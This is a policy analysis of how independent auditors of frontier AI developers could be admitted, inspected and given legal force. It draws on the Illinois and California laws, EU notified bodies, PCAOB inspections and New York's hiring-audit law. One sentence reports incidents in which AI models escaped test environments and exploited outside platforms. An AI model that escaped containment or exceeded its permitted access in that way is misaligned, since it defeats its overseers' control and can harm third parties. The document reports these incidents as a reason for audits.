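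An AI verifier's effectiveness is hard to prove. A government can measure whether a private road safety regulator reduces deaths, but it can't wait to see which AI verifier's clients cause fewer catastrophes. It would have to judge verifiers on their methods, files and results on test cases.

| Arrangement | Who admits the auditor | On what proof | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Nobody; the developer chooses | "Demonstrated competence", with no official check | Nobody |
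| California register | Government Operations Agency | Information that the auditor files | The agency, after notice |
| California IVO designation | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications and methods, judged against criteria still to come | The agency, under procedures still to come |
| March 2025 draft of SB 813 | Attorney General | A plan for keeping risks acceptable | Attorney General |
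| Accredited certifier of management systems | Accreditation body | Files, interviews and watched audits | Accreditation body |
| EU notified body | National authority | Accreditation or equivalent documents | National authority; the European Commission can investigate |

EU notified bodies are private or public organisations that check certain products before they go on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority assesses each applicant's competence, independence and insurance, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation. Notified bodies check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI inside regulated products. They don't approve general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises, so a developer can't get this kind of European certificate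 for a frontier model.

The British government chose to develop the profession before regulating it. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called for a group of interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support certification or registration of individuals. The government also considered accrediting assurance firms but judged the standards too immature. This avoids giving official approval on weak grounds, but for now Britain has no licence to revoke when an auditor does poor work.

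Under the US House draft of June 2026, a verifier could lose its federal licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This ground for removal needs care, because a verifier can do good work and still miss a fault that nobody knew how to find. If verifiers expect to lose their licences for every such fault, they may refuse the riskiest clients. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), so federal licensing might replace the state arrangements before anyone had learned much from them.

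A bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress takes the opposite approach and requires no licence for evaluators. This would let new specialists start work quickly, but somebody would still have to decide whose findings count. If the developer decided, the position would be much the same as in Illinois. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which an independent body would accredit and fund evaluators. Combining the two roles would make evaluators less dependent on developers but very dependent on the clearinghouse, so they would need a separate body to appeal to.

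Developers could also set up their own standards body to approve auditors. They know the technology best and could move fast. But the companies that pay for audits would then also control entry to the market, and could exclude a firm known for harsh reports. A public authority would at least need to approve the body's rules and hear appeals from rejected auditors.

### Why admission is not enough

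Every arrangement in the table tests auditors mainly before they do the work that matters. Financial auditing shows that much can still go wrong afterwards, even in a profession with examinations, licences and detailed standards.

Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose audits, read the working papers and question the auditors who did them. The most serious category of deficiency covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

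| Year of inspection | Audits with such a deficiency, all inspected firms | The four largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 30% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits and the harder parts of them, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it may still be correct, so these figures don't mean that two in five American audits are unsound. But all of these firms had met the profession's entry requirements and knew that inspectors might come. First-time auditors of AI safety, working without detailed standards, would probably do worse.

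Inspection also seems to change how auditors behave. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of American-listed companies, comparing those in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its internal controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it suggests that the mere prospect of inspection makes auditors less lenient.

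Inspectors also need supervision. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff had used it to improve the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. An inspector of AI audits should choose files late, keep the choice secret and require the auditor to lock each file soon after signing the report.

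### Inspecting an AI safety audit

There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so a supervisor could inspect every compliance audit for the first few years. In the running example, an inspector would start by checking whether the auditor compared the developer's list of twelve models with computing records, and whether anyone opened the logs behind the test reports. The inspector could also choose two logs that the auditor hadn't examined and check them. For Model 7, the inspector would look for the dated decision rules and ask why the auditor accepted a trial with six altered copies.

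Inspectors should hesitate to replace an auditor's reasonable judgement with their own. The biologist who thought five out of six was a strong result may have been wrong, but she gave a reason that other experts could assess. A file that gives no reason is a much clearer failure. Supervisors who punish auditors for every disagreement will teach them to write vague conclusions.

Rerunning the technical work can be expensive. Stan reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies charge by, and that OpenAI paid for them. A supervisor with a budget of $5 million could afford only a few reruns of that size and might also have to ask developers for free use of their models. A law requiring developers to provide the computing would be better, because inspectors would not have to negotiate for it.

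Neither the Illinois Act nor AB 1405 provides for routine inspections. California's agency could make them a condition of IVO designation, since it has to write the criteria. The agency would have to compete with auditors and developers for staff who can interpret test logs.

### Admitting the first auditors

When a new standard appears, accreditation bodies get applicants without a track record. They usually let an applicant carry out an early audit before accreditation and send an assessor to watch. A regulator could do the same here and give new auditors a provisional status that expires after, say, two years. Without an expiry date, the regulator would have to prove incompetence to remove a weak firm.

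In a supervised pilot, a developer would volunteer for an audit with no legal consequences while officials observed. They would learn how long the work takes and which requests for evidence cause problems. California could organise a pilot between May 2027, when its IVO criteria are due, and January 2028, when the Illinois duty begins. The volunteers may well be the developers with the tidiest records, though, so a pilot will probably make audits look easier than they are.

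A regulator that tests applicants on invented case files with planted faults needs more than one file. Suppose a firm finds 70% of serious faults, which is poor. If a file contains five, the firm has a 17% chance of finding them all (0.7⁵), assuming each find is independent. With three files and 15 faults, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The regulator needs to replace the files after each round, since firms will talk about what was in them.

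A regulator can also order back-checks like those in Gujarat, with a second firm redoing part of a provisional auditor's first real audit. This is the most realistic test and the most expensive. A moderately thorough audit costs an estimated $1 million, so repeating a quarter of the work would cost around $250,000, or more if the second firm spends weeks learning how the developer operates. The expense should be worthwhile for each new firm's first audit, and perhaps for one in five of its later audits.

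Provisional auditors should not all have the same permissions. A firm that has checked records well but has no biologist might be allowed to report on whether tests took place, but not on whether they were good enough. It would gain full status once it had shown the missing skill. SB 813 doesn't mention provisional or partial designations, but its general instruction to develop criteria and procedures seems broad enough to include them.

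### How much legal force a private judgement may carry

An auditor's conclusion can have very different consequences under different laws. Under the Illinois Act, it gives information to the Attorney General, who must still prove a violation in court. In California, it may be one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. A stricter law could forbid a developer to release a model until a licensed private verifier approved it, just as European law forbids the sale of some products without a notified body's certificate.

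American courts are wary of letting private parties make binding public decisions, particularly about their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which a private company helped calculate telephone companies' payments into a public fund but the federal regulator kept the power to decide.

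Those cases concern Congress. Limits under state constitutions vary, but they tend to depend on similar questions: whether the legislature set clear standards, whether officials can review the private decision, and whether the private body has a stake in the outcome. The Illinois audit should easily meet these limits because the auditor decides so little. California's working groups also look safe, even though they include engineers from competing companies, because they only advise the agency.

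The November recommendations come closer to handing the state's decisions to IVOs. If the state required "adequate" biology tests and an IVO turned that into a rule that testers must find 80% of altered copies, the IVO would have made the most important decision. The state could avoid this by approving each test procedure before it took effect and letting developers appeal against individual findings. The proposed emergency shutdowns raise less concern because officials would issue the order, and they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court, although it would apply in the meantime.

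For Model 7, the lead auditor concluded only that the developer had not shown its tests to be adequate. That finding is useful to a regulator, but if it automatically triggered a ban, it would keep a valuable product off the market because two teams disagreed about a small trial. An official could instead order a larger trial and allow a limited release until the result came in. The more a private judgement harms a company, the stronger the company's claim to have a public official reconsider it.

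That official must be able to disagree with the auditor. At the federal level, the obvious source of expertise is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research, and according to two former officials its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House. An office in that condition might sign whatever a licensed verifier sent it. The official's decision would then really be the verifier's, and a developer or worried citizen who appealed would get the verifier's answer again.

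## Deciding whether audits should wait for settled standards

AI safety audits still lack agreed criteria, enough qualified auditors and a supervisor with the staff to check the auditors' work. Several trade associations concluded that Illinois should have settled these matters before requiring audits. On 2 June 2026, Bos of NetChoice asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove its audit clause, and another association made a similar request three days later. Pritzker signed the bill with the clause intact. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to buy these audits, had supported the bill.

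### The case for waiting

NetChoice's argument is about fairness. A law that punishes a company for not doing something should leave it a way to do it. Illinois developers must retain a competent auditor, but no firm has to accept the work. If every competent firm declines, the developer could face a penalty for a shortage it didn't cause. Bos also argued that time alone would not solve the problem, because the bill gives nobody the job of writing audit methods or certifying auditors. (Bos's complaint about vague terms is a separate matter, which concerns the criteria.)

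The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted the state to investigate before it legislated. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) lists four questions: whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep their work consistent, and whether it needs to license them. CCIA expected that legislating without these answers would lead to inconsistent evaluations and "process for process's sake". A study is much cheaper than a round of bad audits, and legislators find it easier to change a plan than a law they have already defended in public.

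The Business Software Alliance (BSA) made two further arguments in letters about California's bills. The first is that early rules can lock in poor methods. Once a state has approved certain auditors, those firms train staff in their own methods, sell those methods to clients and have a reason to resist better ones. BSA warned in August 2026 that designating auditors too soon could favour particular methods and benchmarks before anyone knows which work. The second argument is that rules may differ from place to place. A developer could face one kind of audit in Illinois, another in California and a third in Europe, and spend its money on reconciling them. In *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), BSA points out that American policy has long favoured international standards, for which experts usually do technical research before drafting.

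BSA prefers impact assessments, in which a company examines in writing what harm its own system could do and how it will prevent that harm. Companies already do this for privacy. An impact assessment needs no new profession and exposes no secrets to outsiders. Unlike an audit after release, it also makes the people who build the system think about its dangers while they can still change it.

### Which replies meet which arguments

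The best answer to NetChoice, made by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is that the first audits will mostly check a company against its own framework. This removes most of the supposed impossibility of complying, because a developer can keep promises it wrote itself. The auditor can also borrow working methods from other fields. However, this answer doesn't help a developer that can't find an auditor, and it doesn't provide criteria for assessing internal controls. The penalty for a first violation is also smaller than NetChoice suggested, because the $3 million maximum applies only to repeat violations.

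There is some evidence that companies can find auditors. Google and Meta, both longtime members of NetChoice and CCIA, have agreed under the White House commitment to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, a year before Illinois requires it. Their trade associations don't necessarily speak for them, and hiring a firm doesn't prove it is competent. But if all six signatories hire auditors, it will be hard to argue that none are available. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill is weaker evidence. They presumably thought they could comply, but they may also have preferred a mild law to a harsher one, or expected the audits to burden their competitors more.

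The 2028 start date leaves time for the study CCIA wanted, since Pritzker signed the Act almost 18 months before the audit duty begins. But Illinois has not ordered a study, and CCIA wanted the result to decide whether audits happen at all. The NYU Stern Center adds that the law will itself create auditors and methods. This is plausible for auditors, because a firm has little reason to hire a biologist for audits that nobody buys. A study done before there is any demand might therefore find only that there is no supply. The claim is less plausible for standards, which take longer to develop and which no single firm profits from writing.

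Neither reply answers CCIA's question about consistency. Nobody has yet measured how often two competent teams would reach the same conclusion about the same developer, and Illinois's deadline won't get this measured unless someone pays for the work.

BSA's warning about poor methods is the strongest argument for waiting. It applies less to Illinois than to California, because the Illinois Act does not approve auditors or set a method, and developers' frameworks must describe how they use international standards. But methods can become entrenched without official approval. In Europe's platform audits, auditors at first declined to judge matters under investigation, and some were still doing so in the third round. The first Illinois report will probably become a template too, whether or not it is good. The risk that standards will diverge looks easier to manage. CalMatters reports that the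 experts advising California want state standards to refer to national and international ones.

The impact assessments that BSA proposes instead are much weaker than audits, at least for catastrophic risks. A developer's framework and risk reports already do much of what an impact assessment does. The audit is meant to check whether they are true. With Anthropic's staff survey, for example, it took an outside reviewer to notice that some participants had changed their answers. If Illinois had chosen impact assessments alone, the developer would have judged its own work and nobody would have had a duty to check it. BSA was writing mainly about systems that make important decisions about consumers, such as hiring or lending software. For many of the thousands of companies that use them, an impact assessment may well be better value than an audit.

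Waiting also has a downside that none of the letters takes into account. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Audits might not have prevented these incidents, but the incidents make it harder to assume that the years before standards arrive will be harmless. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench bad policies and those that delay may leave people exposed. Unlike most safety rules, audits produce some of the evidence needed for a later decision.

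### New York City required audits before it had an auditing profession

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. No official body accredited bias auditors. The city postponed enforcement from January to July 2023 while it finished its rules.

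Those rules did give auditors a precise calculation. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (fewer than 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the decision, and each employer decides whether its tool meets that description. An employer with no audit report may have no such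 tool, may have read the law narrowly to exclude its tool, or may have ignored the rules.

The state comptroller's December 2025 review also found weak enforcement. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, and three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office.

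This suggests that an audit law doesn't create a working audit market by itself. If employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and nobody checks, there is little demand for audits. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 people working under the law, also reported that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool and that auditors struggled to get data. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

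But New York's experience doesn't show that the city should have waited for better standards. The auditors already had an exact formula, and a more advanced one would not have made employers publish anything. Illinois has avoided the worst loophole, since a company can't easily argue about whether its revenue exceeds $500 million. The Illinois Attorney General could still repeat New York's other mistake by waiting for complaints.

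### American company audits came before formal auditing standards

The history of financial auditing gives more support to starting early. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant, and a 1934 law extended the principle to companies whose shares were already trading. At the time, accountants had published guidance on audit procedures, but the profession had no formal list of auditing standards.

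In December 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, had been inventing part of its business. Its president was a convicted swindler living under a false name. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist, including some $10 million of stock in warehouses and $9 million that customers supposedly owed. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years. Its staff had examined the paperwork without inspecting the stock or asking customers to confirm their debts, because normal practice required neither.

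The accountants' professional institute changed that practice within a year and made both checks normal. In 1941 the SEC began to require auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", but the institute's members did not approve the first formal list of those standards until 1948. For seven years, auditors had to vouch for following standards that nobody had formally set out. They managed because they knew roughly what careful colleagues did. NetChoice's claim that nobody can follow such a phrase without a finished standard is hard to reconcile with this history, especially as Illinois uses the same phrase.

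The comparison makes the Illinois law look better than it should in one way, because the United States already had a large accounting profession in 1933. New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, and many large companies had bought audits voluntarily. The securities laws gave accountants more work and responsibility, but they didn't have to create the profession. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether demand can produce a profession where one barely exists.

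The McKesson case also shows that people can be harmed while auditors learn from practice. Compulsory audits didn't stop the fraud, and the profession improved its methods after investors had been deceived. Investors can survive a false balance sheet, but if AI auditors learn of a missing check, like the warehouse visits omitted at McKesson, through a catastrophe, the lesson will come too late for many people. This is a reason to look for faults early, through back-checks and planted errors. It is not much of a reason to postpone audits, since without them the profession would probably not have added the missing checks.

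### Europe set a date and the standards came late

The European Union's AI Act provides the best recent case for waiting. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to recruit staff or judge creditworthiness. To show compliance, companies were meant to rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

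The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed by a wide margin. The missing standards were a major reason the EU decided in 2026 to delay the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

This weakens the claim that a legal deadline causes standards to be written. Europe had a deadline, an official request and experienced standards bodies, and the standards still weren't ready in time. A late postponement is also unfair to the companies that prepared, and the others learn that they can ignore the next deadline. If Illinois changes its timetable, it should do so early in 2027, before developers sign contracts with auditors.

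Outside checks can still start without standards. Companies were always free to show compliance in other ways. For certain biometric systems, the Act requires a provider to use a notified body if there are no harmonised standards, whereas a provider that applies such standards may assess itself. The EU also did not wait for standards before imposing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025, about three weeks after the code of practice explaining how to meet them was published, and the Commission's power to impose fines followed a year later.

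We can't tell from the delay how quickly the standards would have arrived without a deadline, and they might have taken longer. The standards were also not the only reason for the delay, because European governments were under pressure to reduce the burden of regulation generally. And the high-risk duties cover thousands of providers selling very different products, whereas Illinois needs the audit to work for perhaps half a dozen companies.

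### The studies in Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia ordered a study mainly because of a threat to its federal funding, although CCIA presented Virginia and Connecticut as states that had taken the more careful course. According to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), the bill as introduced would have let independent verification organisations apply to the state's IT agency for a licence. Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the House version, said he turned his bill into a study because President Trump had threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) quotes him as saying that $1.48 billion was at stake. But he also said the delay would let Virginia learn from other states.

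The governor signed the study bill after it passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other (Fathom, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* assigns the study to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a body of legislators, not to the "Department of Innovation and Technology" that CCIA named. The commission had to consider the size of the risks, the available metrics, existing standards for reducing risk, ways to test whether measures to reduce risk work, other states' practices and the cost to the state. If it favoured a framework for verifiers, it also had to consider a licensing scheme and which agency could run it.

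These questions are sensible, but they don't directly include CCIA's first one, whether qualified auditors exist. They do include what other states are doing, and that part of the study would find little if every state waited for a study before acting.

JCOTS had to report by 1 November 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published the report by early December, so its conclusions, if it reached any, are unknown. Chatbots seem to have taken priority. The agenda for its 5 August meeting (JCOTS, 2026) lists presentations on chatbots, an app store bill and government web domains, but nothing on independent verification. WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* reports that the commission approved principles for chatbot laws at an October meeting. This doesn't prove that it dropped the study, since a commission can write a report without discussing it at these meetings.

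Hayes, who chairs the commission, has promised AI regulation in the 2027 session and expects it to cover chatbots, children's safety and online privacy (Radio IQ's *Delegate*, 2026). Virginia would also have trouble supervising verifiers. Legislative researchers found that the office that drafts the state's laws has "limited technology law expertise". *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports unclear rules and a lack of guidance on assessing AI risks. The study act names that agency as a possible licensor. CCIA's question about licensing is therefore a good one, though the answer may be that a state needs to build the capacity first.

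Connecticut went further than a study in May 2026, when its legislature passed a bill with a pilot programme in which the state sets safety goals and approves independent organisations to check whether AI products meet them. Companies choose whether to take part, and those that pass get a seal of approval and some evidence to use if they are sued. Fathom (2026), which promotes this model, says that an earlier bill, the one CCIA cites, had similar language. A pilot is better than a study for finding out whether auditors exist, because they have to apply and do the work. But Illinois will learn less from it about compulsory audits, since a developer with a missing test has a strong reason to stay out.

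### Starting in stages

Illinois can act on several of the industry's objections without postponing the audits. It has about 13 months left, and some of the measures need no new law.

The first audits could concentrate on factual questions, such as whether each new model has a dated test record and whether the testers used the promised version. Auditors from several fields could answer these questions with high confidence. In a later cycle, auditors could judge whether the tests were good enough, once there has been time to compare how different teams judge the same file.

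Because the Act requires conclusions as well as factual findings, either legislators would have to amend it, or auditors could give reasonable assurance on the facts and only limited assurance on the rest. Either way, the later stage needs a fixed date. Without one, auditors might keep to procedures, as the auditors of Europe's platforms were comfortable doing, and developers would be unlikely to object.

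Confidential pilot audits would reveal practical problems before those problems have legal consequences. Two or three developers could each let a prospective auditor examine one release while state officials watch, and the officials could publish what they learned without naming the companies. Developers will worry that the pilot could uncover a broken promise, since California's law already applies to them and a court might order them to produce the auditor's notes. So officials would have to agree beforehand on how they will use any findings, though they shouldn't promise to ignore a serious danger. It would also be safer for them to read documents on the developer's premises, because the Illinois exemption from freedom-of-information requests might not cover papers from a voluntary pilot.

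Reducing penalties in the first cycle would answer NetChoice's complaint most directly. The Attorney General could announce that the office won't seek penalties in 2028 from a developer that made a documented effort to find a competent auditor and failed, or whose auditor made an honest mistake about method. Normal penalties would still apply to a company that refused an audit, withheld records or broke its own framework. Europe's year without fines for general-purpose models is a precedent. A blanket amnesty would go too far, because the lack of auditing standards doesn't excuse a developer for skipping a test it promised to run.

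Finally, legislators could set a review for 2030, after two rounds of audits. The reviewers would ask how much the audits cost, which faults they found, how often second teams agreed, and whether any method had become standard without good reason. Such a review is the best answer to BSA's worry that early rules will outlast their usefulness. Unlike an open-ended delay, it lets the audits continue unless someone decides to stop them. After Enron, Congress required auditors to report on the internal controls of listed companies. The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The exemption may have been right for companies of that size, but it shows that a delay meant to allow preparation can become permanent.

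| Date | Already on the calendar | What Illinois could add |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2027 | The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January; the White House signatories' minimum internal standards are due on 31 January; California's criteria for independent verification organisations are due on 1 May | Legislators decide the scope of the first audits and the date of the review |
| June to September 2027 | | Two or three pilot audits; the state's emergency management agency drafts guidance on what an adequate audit involves |
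| October and November 2027 | | Officials publish the lessons; the Attorney General explains how penalties will apply in 2028; developers sign contracts with auditors |
| December 2027 | California's register of auditors probably opens; Europe's postponed high-risk duties begin | Auditors agree with developers on access and on how to store evidence |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois framework and audit duties begin | The first audits start with the factual questions |

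The spring matters most for changes that require an amendment. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after 31 May can't take effect until the following June unless three fifths of the members of each chamber vote for an earlier date. The original bill had far more support than that, but it would be unwise to count on the same support for an amendment that some legislators may see as a concession to industry.

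### Evidence that would favour delay

The lack of a finished standard isn't a sufficient reason to postpone the first audits. In a letter in August 2025, BSA doubted that auditing would be mature enough by 2027, and in another a year later it still called a state scheme premature. In the first letter, it said the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. But BSA didn't say in either letter how much of each would be enough, so nobody could tell when to stop waiting. Some other findings would justify delaying at least part of the audit.

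If several developers published reasonable terms by the autumn of 2027 and received no offer from a competent, independent team, NetChoice would have been right about the shortage of auditors. The White House signatories will provide an early indication. Firms' reasons for refusing would matter, because fear of unlimited liability needs a different remedy from a lack of biologists.

Pilots might also show that auditors make too many mistakes even on matters of fact. Suppose a report contains 12 factual findings, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the report has a 46% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹²). At an error rate of 1%, that chance falls to 11%. If the error rate in the pilots were closer to 5% than to 1%, Illinois should delay until auditors had better methods of checking. Disagreement about whether tests were good enough would be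 a weaker reason to delay, because the state could postpone only that question.

Audits could also take scarce people away from more useful safety work, a possible reason to wait that the industry letters largely omit. If each team had the mix described earlier, nine-person teams at six developers would need 54 people, including 12 specialists in model testing and six biologists. METR already struggles to hire. If evaluators began to turn down tests of dangerous new models because they were busy checking last year's records, the audits could make people less safe. Developers could reduce the problem by spreading their audits over the year so that one team serves several of them, and accounting staff could do most of the record checks.

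A short delay would also make sense if a good standard were nearly ready, such as one that experts had already tested on real cases and expected to finish within six months. If a committee had yet to agree on a draft, the wait could last years. Legislators who wanted to wait could write a law under which audits begin once the standard is ready, or on a set date if it is still not finished.
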